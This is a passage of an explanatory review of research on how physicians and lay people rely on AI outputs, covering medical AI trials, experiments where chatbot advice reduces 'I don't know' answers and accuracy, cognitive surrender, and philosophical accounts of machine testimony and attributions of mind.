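Chance can't explain the average rating of 67.6. With only six or seven untreated "high" patients, a 20-point difference between the two recovery rates could easily arise by chance, but chance would make the drug look harmful about as often as helpful. A physician who pooled both groups would also have had about 25 untreated patients to compare with 35 treated ones.

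The physicians' opinions of AI seem to have mattered little. Vinas and colleagues expected the labels to have more influence on people who liked AI or rated this system as reliable, but they found no significant effect of either in the first experiment. They didn't ask about either in the second.

AI's role in causing the effect is less clear. No group of physicians saw the patients without labels or with labels from a human expert. Earlier experiments by Vinas and colleagues found the same pattern among members of the public without explicitly describing the classification as an AI's. People may trust any official-looking classification too much. If so, AI classifications are influential mainly because software can produce so many of them.

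The physicians also had some reason to believe the labels. The instructions didn't mention whether anyone had validated the system, and Vinas and colleagues think most participants probably assumed someone had. Most doctors are trained to follow established classifications unless they have a strong reason not to. In a real clinic, they would also know each patient's history and could choose among several treatments. The experiment shows that immediate feedback is not enough to expose a wrong label, at least over 60 patients, but it didn't measure how often wrong labels go unnoticed in hospitals.

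### Why a label may be harder to correct than a recommendation

A mechanic can show that a fire warning about one engine was false. One patient's outcome can't refute a label of "high sensitivity" in the same way, because the label is a claim about probabilities, and some highly sensitive patients will fail to recover even if it is accurate.

Suppose 85% of "high" patients and 55% of "low" patients recover on the drug if the label is accurate, and 70% of both recover if it is meaningless. Each treated "high" patient who fails to recover doubles the odds that the label is meaningless, because this happens 30% of the time if it is meaningless and 15% if it is accurate. But each one who recovers lowers those odds by about 18%. A physician who starts from even odds would typically need to treat about 25 patients of each kind to reach 20 to 1 odds that the label is meaningless. That could take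 months, and few physicians keep a tally.

A label also affects which evidence the doctor collects. A doctor who rarely or never gives the drug to patients labeled "low" has little or no chance to see it work for them. The label can also stay in a patient's file after the original decision, as the "93% match" did in Robert Dillon's, so a later doctor may take it as background information about the patient rather than an AI's suggestion.

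These are reasons to expect labels to be more persistent than advice, but none of the studies here compares the two. A direct test would give some physicians the label "high sensitivity" and others the advice "give the drug" for the same patients, then compare how quickly each group noticed that the AI was useless.

### A live assistant and a hospital chatbot

*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) examines an assistant that listens to a consultation and displays possible diagnoses during it. Thirteen family physicians in Spain held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients played by a language model. The researchers chose difficult cases but did not plant any errors.

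When physicians could see the assistant, its leading suggestion was wrong in 51 of 140 consultations, and the physician's first diagnosis matched the wrong suggestion in 29 of those (57%). The assistant also ran in the other 120 consultations, where physicians couldn't see it. It was wrong in 47 of those, and the physician made the same mistake in 19 (40%). Much of the agreement when the assistant was visible therefore came from cases that led physicians and the software to the same mistake separately, although many researchers would have reported it as over-reliance.

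After adjusting for differences between physicians and cases, the gap is about 17 percentage points (95% confidence interval −2.7 to +36.8, P = 0.09). This result is compatible with both no effect on over-reliance and a large one.

The benefit of the assistant was clearer. Physicians could submit up to three diagnoses, and the right one was among them in 74.6% of consultations with the assistant and 62.3% without it. With the assistant, accuracy was about 44 points higher on the hardest quarter of cases and about 8 points lower on the easiest quarter. However, Cusacovich and colleagues defined a case's difficulty by how badly unassisted physicians had done on it. Cases on which those physicians were lucky therefore count as easy, and assisted physicians will tend to look worse on them even if the assistant does no harm. The same bias exaggerates the benefit on hard cases. The unassisted physicians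 also had no access to reference works, and the assistant's maker, Medsys AI, is among the authors' listed affiliations.

A trial with real patients found no sign that physicians were copying an AI. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (Tao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested PreA, a chatbot that interviews patients before they see a specialist and then writes the specialist a report with the patient's history, possible diagnoses and suggested tests. The trial included 2,069 patients and 111 specialists at two hospitals in western China. Consultations were 28.7% shorter for patients who had used PreA on their own than for patients who hadn't used it.

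To check whether specialists had copied the chatbot's text, Tao and colleagues tested whether a classifier could tell the notes of specialists who had received a PreA report from those of specialists who hadn't. It scored 0.57 on a measure where 1 is perfect, which was no better than chance (P = 0.81). Separate comparisons of medical histories, examinations, diagnoses, tests and treatment plans showed no significant differences either. Tao and colleagues call this "compelling evidence against the direct adoption" of the chatbot's text.

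That conclusion is too strong. The trial found that specialists' notes agreed with PreA's diagnoses in 66.7% of cases and disagreed with its reports in only 2.8% to 5.7%, depending on the topic. The remaining notes were blank on the point. If PreA was usually right, either good independent judgement or wholesale copying could produce these figures, because both would lead to much the same notes. To tell them apart, one would need to check what the specialists wrote when PreA was wrong.

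The specialists spent an average of 15 seconds reading each PreA report. Of the 72 who found the chatbot useful for making decisions, 63 named its preliminary diagnoses among its most valuable features. They evidently paid attention to its suggestions, even if this had no detectable effect on their notes. The trial is good evidence that PreA did not dramatically change specialists' notes, but only weak evidence about what they do when it makes a mistake.

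### Planted errors and real error rates

An obvious objection to much of this research is that the machines fail far too often. Few hospitals would knowingly buy a mammography system that was wrong on 12 of 40 images. The studies differ widely in this respect:

| Study | Share of outputs that were wrong | What happened when the output was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Skitka | 12% (planted) | Students missed 41% of unannounced events and followed 65% of false instructions |
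| Dratsch and colleagues | 30% of the last 40 (planted) | Radiologists rated 54.5% to 80.2% of images wrongly |
| Knee scans | 9% (the AI's own errors) | Clinicians misdiagnosed 33%, compared with 23% of the same scans without AI |
| Cusacovich and colleagues | 36% (the AI's own errors on hard cases) | Physicians made the same error in 57%, compared with 40% when they couldn't see the output |

The objection is right about the total amount of harm. Let q be the share of outputs that are wrong, g the gain in users' accuracy when the output is right, and h the loss when it is wrong. The system improves average accuracy if

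(1 − q) × g > q × h

In Skitka's simulation, the aid raised accuracy by about 13 points on events where it worked and lowered it by about 52 points on events where it failed. At those rates, it would have improved overall accuracy if it failed on fewer than about one event in five. For the knee scans, the AI raised accuracy by 11 points when it was right and lowered it by 10 when it was wrong. It was right 91% of the time, so the gains far outweighed the losses.

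But the formula treats h as fixed, and h may depend on q. Someone who sees an error every few minutes has a reason to keep checking, and may stop after a month without seeing one. If so, experiments with frequent errors exaggerate how much harm a good system does in total but underestimate how likely people are to accept each error. None of the studies in the table varied the error rate, so they can't show how large this effect is.

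Some systems in use are also much worse than their buyers expect. Sánchez cites a deployed model for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, that had an AUC of only 0.63 when independent researchers tested it (0.5 is guessing). A model can also be wrong in a consistent way that an average error rate doesn't show. AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports an experiment by Sarah Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI models lowered clinicians' diagnostic accuracy by more than 11 percentage points, while standard models with explanations raised it by more than four.

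A second objection is that simulated patients can't be harmed, so participants may check less carefully than they would at work. They may also check more carefully, because they know someone is studying them. The best answer to both objections is to test a system on real patients and count outcomes that include the users' mistakes.

MASAI, the largest such trial that Sánchez reviews, randomly assigned about 106,000 women in Sweden to have their mammograms read with AI support or by the standard method. Radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under the standard method, and had 44% less reading to do. If they had been missing cancers that the AI failed to flag, more cancers should have been found between screening rounds, but there were 1.55 of these per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without it. The difference could be due to chance, but it does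 not suggest a large increase in omission errors. In a trial with 685 colonoscopy patients, software that marks possible growths also raised the share of patients in whom doctors found a precancerous one, from 40.4% to 54.8%.

These trials are stronger evidence than any simulation on whether to use the two systems, but they don't contradict the experiments. Doctors who use the systems can find more cancers on average and still accept a wrong output in a case they would have judged correctly alone. The experiments suggest that expertise makes this less likely but doesn't prevent it. In one trial that Sánchez reviews, even physicians trained in AI followed erroneous advice.

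Short trials also can't show how years of using AI affect a doctor's own skill. In another colonoscopy study, the share of patients in whom doctors found a precancerous growth *without* AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4% after the doctors began using it routinely. The study didn't randomly assign doctors to use AI, so something else may have caused the fall. If AI did cause it, experiments that compare a doctor's aided and unaided answers will become harder to interpret, because years of working with AI will have affected the unaided answers too.

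## How people use answers from language models

The radiologists and pilots in these experiments used systems that each performed one task and produced ratings, marks or warnings. A chatbot produces sentences in response to almost any question, usually without an error rate. One model was asked what vehicle Monica drives in the Italian comedy *Like a Cat on a Highway*. Its answer was that Monica, "played by Monica Bellucci, drives an Alfa Romeo Giulia Quadrifoglio". In the film, Paola Cortellesi plays Monica, who drives a Toyota Aygo.

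### A sentence instead of a score

That reply is still a statistical estimate. A language model builds text from tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software picks one, often with some randomness. The probability of a whole reply is the product

P(reply) = P(token 1 | question) × P(token 2 | question, token 1) × …

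A language model assigns a probability to each wording of a reply, which is different from the chance that the reply is true. As answers to "What car does Monica drive?", "Monica drives a Fiat" and "It's a Fiat" make the same claim, but each has its own probability. A true claim that people can word in many ways may therefore have a low probability in any one wording. Chat interfaces rarely show these probabilities.

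Test results are also less helpful for judging a language model's answers than a classifier's. A pathologist can ask how far off the tumour-cell software was on similar slides. To judge the reply about Monica's car, a user would need to know how often the model is right about minor visual details in Italian films, and nobody records that. Ibrahim and colleagues warn that a model's versatility can mislead users into thinking it is competent at everything.

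A chatbot's reply usually includes reasons as well, but these may not be how the model arrived at its answer. For the experiment described below, Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, needed explanations for both right and wrong answers, so they asked ChatGPT why a given answer was correct. It produced a fluent paragraph in either case.

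### Giving up "I don't know"

People who don't know the answer to a question can say so, which philosophers call suspending judgement. Most experiments on AI advice require an answer to every question, so they can't detect whether the advice changes how often people suspend judgement.

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 participants. Each participant answered six questions about details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform or an animal on the bow of a ship, and could answer "I don't know". The researchers chose details that people rarely write about online, so that a language model would tend to make up an answer. The model, Step 3.5 Flash, was wrong almost every time. Some participants could see its answers and others worked alone.

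In Study 1a, participants who asked for advice got a live reply from the model. The later studies used three stored replies per question and showed one at random. Studies 2 to 4 also paid some participants for accuracy. Without such payment, the results were:

| Study | All participants | Advice | "I don't know" without AI | "I don't know" with AI | Correct without AI | Correct with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
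| 1a | 314 | On request | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| 1b | 310 | On request | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| 2 | 812 | On request | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 3 | 843 | On request | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 4 | 853 | Always displayed | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |

Marcoccia and colleagues report that, across the unpaid groups combined, correct answers fell from 27.5% to 9.2% of all questions, including those that participants declined to answer. In Study 3, wrong answers rose from about 41% of questions to 88%. Of those 47 percentage points, 30 correspond to the fall in "I don't know" and 17 to the fall in correct answers. So the AI led some people away from answers they would have got right, as well as supplying answers to people who would otherwise have said "I don't know".

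Only Study 2 measured confidence. On a scale from 0 to 100, unpaid participants' average confidence was 29.6 without AI and 75.9 with it. Part of this gap may come from people who said they didn't know and so reported low confidence. But even if all of them had reported zero, the average for the remaining answers without AI would have been only about 36.

Displaying the advice automatically made little difference. Among unpaid participants, "I don't know" answers fell by 30 points in Study 3, where they had to ask for advice, and by 33 points in Study 4, where it was always on the screen. However, unpaid participants in Study 3 asked for advice on an average of 5.3 of the six questions, so they saw it most of the time anyway. The comparison shows that advice can influence people who haven't requested it, but not how it affects people who would rather not have seen it.

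### Paying for accuracy

In the paid groups, participants earned 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one, and neither gained nor lost by saying "I don't know". If p is the chance that an answer is right, giving it is worth on average

10p − 10(1 − p) = 20p − 10 cents

so it pays to answer only if p is above 50%.

Payment made people more careful with the AI. In Study 3, they asked for advice on 4.5 questions with payment and 5.3 without it. Accuracy with AI rose from 10% to 17% in Study 2, from 11% to 16% in Study 3 and from 7% to 14% in Study 4. But participants still rarely said "I don't know" when they had AI. In Study 3, where every question came with a reminder of the payment rule, payment raised the rate of "I don't know" answers from only 2% to 8% with AI, and from 32% to 41% without it. At the average rates in that study, a paid participant would lose about 36 cents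 over the six questions with AI and about 3 cents without it.

Marcoccia and colleagues predicted that payment would increase "I don't know" answers less when AI was available. None of the three studies found a significant difference of this kind. Payment and AI seem to have had mostly independent effects, although 10 cents is too little to show what people would do if they could lose their job over a mistake.

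### What the film questions can and cannot show

Because the questions were ones the model gets wrong, its advice made people less accurate. The drop in "I don't know" answers therefore can't be explained by people learning from a better source.

Marcoccia and colleagues go further and argue that the change can't be sensible delegation to a reliable tool. The tool was unreliable on these questions, but delegating to it may still have been sensible, because participants had no way of knowing that the researchers had picked questions it would fail. When the researchers put the same questions to three leading commercial models, all three got the one about Monica's car wrong but were often right about the rest. Someone used to such models could reasonably have thought that a chatbot's answer about a film was more than 50% likely to be right. Guo and colleagues judge over-reliance by the information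 people had, so under their definition, replacing "I don't know" with that answer need not be over-reliance.

The experiments also can't show how often chatbots mislead people in everyday use, or whether advice that is usually right would reduce "I don't know" answers as much. All six questions were about films, and few people have much reason to care about a mistake there.

A smaller problem is that two of the 18 stored replies match answers the researchers' own list accepts. One gives a turtle's colour as green, and the other describes a white uniform. If the researchers marked both as correct, someone who copied every reply would have scored about 11% on average. Unpaid participants with AI scored between 7% and 11%, so as a group they did no better than if they had copied every reply.

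### Consistent answers and correct answers

People who can't tell whether an answer is correct can still notice whether it makes sense. Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues watched 16 people answer questions with ChatGPT while thinking aloud. ChatGPT's first answer was wrong in 13 cases, and participants ended up agreeing with it in nine. Several became suspicious when ChatGPT contradicted itself. One participant noticed that it had given two different years for Tesla's first car, questioned it further, and reached the right answer.

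The participants then repeated the tasks with suggested follow-up prompts, such as asking how confident ChatGPT was. They submitted the same answer in 44 of 47 cases, but their confidence rose in 19 and fell in eight. Some said they were more confident because ChatGPT had given the same answer several times. Repeating a measurement is useful when its errors are random, but a model that has learned something false may repeat it every time.

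The main experiment had 308 participants. Each answered eight yes-or-no or two-option questions with the help of "Theta", a fictional chatbot whose replies the researchers had prepared. Half of its answers were wrong. Some replies included an explanation, links to sources, or both, and participants never learned whether an answer was right. The share who agreed with Theta was:

| Theta's answer | Answer only | With explanation | With sources | With both |
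|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 67.2% | 78.2% | 73.4% | 79.9% |
| Wrong | 78.2% | 82.8% | 68.2% | 76.9% |

Participants agreed more often with both right and wrong answers when the answers came with explanations. Without explanations, they agreed with wrong answers more often than right ones because the researchers had deliberately chosen questions that most people get wrong on their own. Doctors may also accept a wrong diagnosis more readily when a language model explains it.

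Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. In one, Theta answered that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for the continent, which makes the share about half. Participants agreed with 69.7% of the wrong answers whose explanations were inconsistent and 83.3% of those whose explanations were consistent. They agreed with about 79% of correct answers that had explanations. Wrong answers with consistent explanations were therefore at least as convincing as correct ones, and agreement varied more with whether the explanation contradicted itself than with whether the answer was correct.

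But the contradictions in Kim and colleagues' study occurred by chance, on only three questions, and only in explanations of wrong answers. Each of those explanations also contained the facts needed to answer correctly, so participants may have responded to the facts rather than to the inconsistency. A better test would use the same questions throughout and add contradictions to explanations of right answers as well. If people mainly look for coherence, they should also reject right answers whose explanations contradict themselves.

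Many participants also missed or ignored the contradiction. They accepted the wrong answer about seven times in ten, even with the population figures, or similar evidence on the other two questions, in front of them.

Sources were more helpful. When shown without an explanation, they reduced agreement with wrong answers by 10 points and increased agreement with right ones by six. Yet 189 of the 308 participants never opened a link. Participants were right 60.1% of the time when they opened at least one and 49.2% of the time when they opened none, though this may be because careful people are more likely to open links. The links in this experiment led to real, relevant pages, which is not always true of a chatbot's citations.

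### Cognitive surrender

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer as one's own with little scrutiny. They distinguish it from cognitive offloading, in which someone delegates part of a task but keeps reasoning about it. Psychologists often divide thinking into fast intuition (System 1) and slow deliberation (System 2). Shaw and Nave's theory adds AI as a "System 3" outside the brain.

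Their three main experiments used seven puzzles in which the obvious answer is wrong. In the classic example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but many people answer 10. Participants could open a chat with ChatGPT beside each puzzle. Hidden instructions made ChatGPT give the right answer to some puzzles and the obvious wrong answer to others, each with a short justification.

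In the first experiment, 121 people worked without AI and 238 had access to it. Those without it solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those with it solved 71.0% when the chatbot's answer was right and 31.5% when it was wrong. They opened the chat on only about half of the puzzles, so these averages understate its influence. If the chat had no effect when people left it closed, then when they opened it

- a right answer raised accuracy by about 25.2 ÷ 0.544 ≈ 46 points
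- a wrong answer lowered accuracy by about 14.3 ÷ 0.528 ≈ 27 points

Among people who opened the chat, 79.8% followed a wrong answer. Some of them would have made the same mistake unaided, as would some of the physicians in Spain who used a live assistant, so the 27-point drop is a better measure of the harm.

People with access to the chatbot were also more confident, averaging 77.0% compared with 65.3% without it, and their confidence did not fall significantly when more of its answers were wrong. Participants who trusted AI more were more likely to follow its mistakes. But they filled in the trust questionnaire after the puzzles, so relying on the chatbot may have affected how much trust they reported.

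The third experiment offered some of its 450 participants 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and told them after each puzzle whether they were right. With this encouragement, the share of wrong answers that people rejected after opening the chat rose from 20.0% to 42.3%. But the incentives and feedback helped people without AI too:

| | Without AI | With a wrong AI answer available | Difference |
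|---|---|---|---|
| No incentives or feedback | 42.4% correct | 30.7% correct | 11.7 points |
| Incentives and feedback | 64.2% correct | 45.5% correct | 18.7 points |

With money and feedback, people rejected more bad advice, but having it available still lowered their accuracy, compared with working alone, by at least as much as it did without them. The drop grew from 11.7 to 18.7 points, though this increase could be due to chance because each participant solved only one puzzle without AI. The experiment also can't separate the effect of money from that of feedback, because the same people received both.

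The term "surrender" describes a mental process, but Shaw and Nave mostly measured its results. Someone who copies an answer without thinking would produce the same data as someone who studies the chatbot's justification and is wrongly persuaded by it. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the experiments also did not test whether the chatbot's human-like features contribute to surrender. Shaw and Nave accept that surrender can be rational if the AI is better at the task.

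### A test with feedback alone

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to an independent test of these findings. Participants answered 30 two-option questions about physics, probability and similar subjects, then discussed five of them with a chatbot for up to five minutes each. The chatbot argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, and participants could change their answers afterwards.

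When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, a consistently accurate chatbot persuaded them 67% of the time and a consistently wrong one 21% of the time. Without this feedback, the accurate chatbot persuaded them 38% of the time and the wrong one 48%. Participants relied heavily on the chatbots from the start and learned that one was unreliable only when they saw evidence of its mistakes, which the conversations alone did not give them.

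People accepted many wrong answers, which supports part of Shaw and Nave's account. But a few corrections changed their behaviour so much that the results fit less well with the idea that they had stopped evaluating the chatbot. Feedback may also have caused much of the change in behaviour in Shaw and Nave's third experiment.

### Knowledge or saved effort?

People could accept a chatbot's answer because they believe it or because accepting it is easier than thinking. Saving effort doesn't explain the film experiments well. The easiest response was "I don't know", which required no thought and, in the paid groups, carried no penalty. Participants in the first four studies instead asked for advice, read it and typed an answer. In Jones and colleagues' experiments, participants had already answered the question, so keeping their answer would have been easier than changing it. Conversations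 with the chatbot also persuaded participants much more than a one-line hint giving its answer, although the hint took less effort to read.

The rise in confidence also suggests that participants believed the answers. Someone who copied an answer just to finish a survey would have no reason to rate their confidence in it at 76 out of 100. But participants risked nothing by giving a high rating, and they may have been rating how confident the reply sounded.

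Other results suggest that belief is only part of the explanation. People who earned money for accuracy asked for less advice and got more answers right, so at least some participants who weren't paid for accuracy had probably accepted answers they could have doubted. Paid survey workers may also feel that they ought to give an answer, and a chatbot supplies one. Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge that their data can't separate trust in the AI from a feeling that there is less to lose by committing to an answer, or from the possibility that fluent text stops people noticing their own uncertainty.

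A bet would measure belief more directly than a rating. After a participant types "a Fiat", the researchers could offer a choice between 50 cents if the answer is right and a lottery ticket with a 60% chance of winning 50 cents. Someone who thinks the answer is at least 60% likely to be right should stick with it, while someone who copied it to save effort should take the ticket. Varying the lottery's odds would show roughly how confident each person is in the answer. The researchers could also make checking easier for some participants, for example by putting a still from the film one click away. If people don't check because it takes effort, many more of them should look, and they should rely on wrong answers less often. People who are already sure of the answer would have little reason to click.

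Even a winning bet would show only that someone thinks an answer is probably right. Someone who treats it as knowledge might also repeat it later without checking it or mentioning where it came from. Researchers could test this by asking participants the same questions a week later, without the chatbot. Some would have forgotten the answers, so a comparison group should first read the same answers in a source they have been told is unreliable. If the chatbot's users were more likely than the comparison group to say that Monica drives a Fiat, and that they remembered it from the film, they would have stopped treating the answer as an estimate.

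## Belief in a system's accuracy and belief in its mind

Someone who accepts a chatbot's answer about Monica's car might say that the chatbot "knows about films". They might mean only that its answers about films are usually right, or they might also mean that it understands the question or is trying to help. Researchers who worry about human-like chatbots often assume that these beliefs go together, and therefore that people who see a chatbot as a kind of person will rely on it too much.

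But people can believe that a system is accurate without believing that it has a mind, and the reverse. A parent who reads 38.2°C on a thermometer believes the number without supposing that the thermometer can think. The user of a companion chatbot, an app that plays the part of a friend or partner, may believe that it cares about them and still doubt what it tells them about history. Having a mind isn't a general reason to be believed, either. Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* that humans certainly have minds, yet one would not ask many of them to calculate the dose of a drug.

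People also talk about machines' thoughts without meaning it literally. In *Three frameworks for AI mentality*, Shevlin (2026) calls such talk "ironic" and compares it to the way readers think about characters in a novel. Some users do mean it literally. In 2022 the Google engineer Blake Lemoine publicly claimed that the company's language model LaMDA was conscious, and sought legal representation for it. Many users of companion chatbots may be unsure how seriously they take the idea. Shevlin cites a survey of more than 3,000 people in 70 countries in which about a third said they had at some point believed that their chatbot was conscious.

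Estimates of how many users believe a chatbot has a mind depend heavily on how researchers ask. Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025), in *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*, had 1,100 people in ten countries chat with GPT-4o for about four minutes. On a rating scale, 75% placed the chatbot on the "conscious" side. But when participants described in their own words what had made it seem human or not, fewer than 0.5% mentioned consciousness. Far more participants mentioned how the conversation flowed (32.1%) and how fast the replies came (22.5%). Asking people about consciousness may therefore create some of the belief that questionnaires record.

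### Instruments and testimony

Philosophers have instead mostly asked what would entitle someone to believe a machine's output. They usually distinguish reading an instrument from taking someone's word for something.

Ernest Sosa's account of instruments requires that the instrument be reliable in the situation and that the user have a good reason to assume it is, such as its past results or other people's recommendations. Freiman and Miller (2020), in *Can Artificial Entities Assert?*, object that the perfectly reliable instrument central to this account is a fiction. Physicists define the second as 9,192,631,770 periods of a particular radiation from caesium atoms, under ideal conditions that cannot occur. Real atomic clocks all tick at slightly different rates, so the official second comes from a weighted average of several clocks, and technicians recalibrate any that drift too far. Similarly,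 early water and mercury thermometers gave the same readings at 0 and 100 degrees but different readings in the same lukewarm bath.

Freiman and Miller conclude that an instrument's reliability depends on people who keep comparing, maintaining and correcting it. Ordinary readings can still be trusted, since someone who glances at a clock showing 1:55:06 normally believes only that it is about 1:55. But when an AI system seems like an instrument, their conclusion suggests asking who compares its outputs with something else and corrects it when they differ.

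Philosophers variously require that a source of testimony believe what it asserts, intend to inform the listener, or take responsibility for the claim. Sanford Goldberg emphasises responsibility. If Penny tells Sam that the clinic is open, she vouches for that particular claim, whereas the makers of Sam's thermometer have vouched for it in general but not for the reading of 38.2°C it gives when he takes his daughter's temperature.

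Freiman and Miller reply that human testimony often lacks this kind of assurance too. They imagine a constable who sends a paperboy to find out how his wife is. The boy asks a neighbour, who asks someone else, and the answer, "She's fine, Constable," is passed back along the same chain. The boy vouches only for having passed the message on. Speakers may not need to believe what they say either. Jennifer Lackey describes a creationist teacher who teaches evolution accurately without believing it, and whose pupils still learn from her.

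Freiman and Miller propose a category called quasi-testimony. A machine's words count as quasi-testimony if its makers designed them to resemble testimony and the words conform to a norm similar to the one for a human speaker. An automated gate announcement at an airport qualifies, because passengers can hold it to the same standard as an announcement by an employee.

A chatbot's reply clearly resembles testimony, but it is less clear that the reply follows the norm. An airport commits to announcing the right gate, but nobody at an AI company has committed to being right about Monica's car. Freiman and Miller also list as a difference between machines and people that computers cannot easily make relevant assertions in situations nobody programmed them for. That is no longer true, because chatbots can now discuss almost anything.

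Duede (2022), in *Instruments, Agents, and Artificial Intelligence*, argues that deep learning, the method behind most modern AI, fits neither category. The paper considers three reasons scientists might have for relying on a trained model.

Duede argues that a good test record isn't enough to justify relying on a model, because models with equally good test results can behave very differently in use and unusual cases can be much more common in the world than a test set suggests. The comparison with instruments fails because scientists know something about how an instrument produces its output. A mercury thermometer depends on a regular physical process, and a computer simulation follows a procedure based on theory. With a deep neural network, scientists can inspect every number inside the model but usually cannot relate those numbers to the thing it makes predictions about. They also don't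 stand in the same relation to a network's processing as they do to an expert's reasoning. Duede accepts that scientists can be justified in relying on such models, but thinks the justification must be of a new kind.

Koskinen (2023), in *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science*, explains why the comparison with a colleague fails. Philosophers in this debate use "trust" more narrowly than it is used in questionnaires, to mean reliance that can be betrayed and not just disappointed. Scientists routinely accept results they lack the expertise to check because they trust the colleagues who produced them. They may also use an instrument they don't understand, provided that someone they trust understands it and takes responsibility. If an AI system is too complex for anyone to fully grasp how it reaches its results, no such person exists, and the system cannot take responsibility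 itself.

A user may not need to understand how a system works to be justified in relying on it. Nobody can fully explain how AlphaFold arrives at a protein's shape, but accountable researchers have compared its predictions with experiments, which gives biologists good reason to rely on it for similar proteins. A chatbot user seldom has such tests for the question at hand. Without them, the user lacks evidence of accuracy, which a correct theory of the chatbot's mind would not supply.

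### Taking an output at face value

Iizuka (2024), in *Taking It Not at Face Value*, proposes classifying beliefs by how the person regards the output, whatever the source really is. Someone who takes the output at face value regards the source as a testifier trying to tell the truth, while someone who interprets it, allowing for how the source tends to go wrong, regards the source as an instrument.

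This gives "instrument" a more favourable meaning than usual. People who mistake an estimate for an instrument reading assume too little error, but Iizuka's instrument user knows about the errors and corrects for them. Iizuka's example is a clock that someone keeps ten minutes fast. Its owner sees 1:55 and correctly believes that it is 1:45. An instrument used in this way doesn't have to be right, but it does have to be wrong in a regular way. Nobody could learn the time from a clock that was sometimes five minutes slow and sometimes four hours fast. (Iizuka calls this regularity stability. It concerns a single source, unlike measurement stability, which concerns agreement between models.)

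People can treat each other as instruments too. According to a well-known anecdote, the investor Joseph Kennedy sold his shares shortly before the Great Depression because a shoeshine boy had advised him to buy, which he took as a sign that prices were about to fall.

Iizuka applies the idea to translation. ChatGPT often translated the philosophical term "reliabilism" into Japanese with words that specialists don't use. A philosopher who had noticed the pattern could substitute the standard term and get a good translation even though ChatGPT was unreliable. Users can also find a chatbot's weak points by sending it many versions of a request, then share the results with other users. Doing this with a human adviser would be rude or impossible.

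This works well for translation because the original text limits what the right answer can be. It would not have helped with Monica's car. Someone who knows that chatbots invent details about obscure films would have reason to doubt that it was an Alfa Romeo, but could not work out from the wrong answer that the car was a Toyota.

The most such a user can do is filter, which means accepting some answers and ignoring others. Iizuka offers a simple model of this. Let *a* be the share of the chatbot's answers that are true. Let *b* be the user's filtering skill, meaning the chance that they believe an answer if it is true and also the chance that they ignore it if it is false. The probability that an answer the user believes is true is then

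P(true | believed) = ab ÷ (ab + (1 − a)(1 − b))

With a = 0.6 and b = 0.9, out of 100 answers the user believes 54 of the 60 true ones and 4 of the 40 false ones. Of the 58 answers they believe, 54 (about 93%) are true. A mediocre source can therefore give someone mostly true beliefs, though this user also ignores six true answers.

The result depends heavily on both numbers. If the user does no better than tossing a coin (b = 0.5), only 60% of their beliefs are true, the same as if they believed every answer. If only 5% of the answers are true, as might be the case for questions like those about obscure films, only 32% of the user's beliefs are true even when b = 0.9.

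Iizuka doesn't claim that people are this good at filtering chatbots. People learn to spot other people's falsehoods, but a chatbot may not give the same signs when it is wrong. Iizuka also mentions the ELIZA effect, named after an early chatbot, in which people project human traits onto a program without realising it. Someone who does this may look for signs of human error, such as hesitation, and find none.

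Here a belief about the chatbot's mind could affect a belief about its accuracy. But Iizuka's two categories depend on whether people allow for error, so they don't correspond to those two beliefs. A pathologist who copies "tumour cells 35%" into a report takes the figure at face value without necessarily thinking that the software is trying to tell the truth. Someone who discounts a friend's exaggerations treats the friend as an instrument, in Iizuka's sense, while knowing that the friend has a mind.

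### Intelligence and feeling

In *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025) tested whether people who credit a chatbot with a mind follow its advice more. In the study, 410 US adults answered 40 questions about which of two countries had the larger or smaller population. After each answer, participants saw what was supposedly ChatGPT's choice and could change their own. The advice actually came from earlier participants, so it was right 62.5% of the time, about as often as the participants themselves.

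Participants also rated ChatGPT's capacity for consciousness and for 20 specific mental states, on scales from 1 to 100. The 20 ratings formed two groups. "Intelligence" covered capacities such as knowing, remembering and planning, and averaged 59. "Experience" covered feelings such as happiness, fear and guilt, and averaged 12. Forty-three percent of participants gave ChatGPT the lowest possible rating for consciousness.

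When the advice contradicted their first answer, participants switched 58% of the time. Those who attributed more intelligence to ChatGPT switched more often (regression coefficient 0.31), and those who attributed more experience to it switched less often (−1.04). The sizes of these coefficients can't be compared directly, because the analysis also allowed the effect of each rating to depend on the other. In a further analysis of individual decisions, the coefficients were almost equal in size, at 0.44 for intelligence and −0.45 for experience.

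For consciousness, Colombatto and colleagues do report correlations, and these differ between what people did and what they said:

| Measures compared | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Consciousness rating and following the advice | −0.10 |
| Consciousness rating and stated trust in ChatGPT on this task | 0.11 |
| Consciousness rating and stated trust in ChatGPT's advice in general | 0.25 |
| Stated trust on this task and following the advice | 0.58 |
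| Stated trust in general and following the advice | 0.41 |

People who thought ChatGPT might be conscious said they trusted it more in general, but they didn't follow its advice more. The data gave strong evidence against a positive link between consciousness ratings and advice-taking, but left open whether the link is slightly negative or zero. Asking only about general trust would have suggested that belief in a chatbot's consciousness makes people rely on it.

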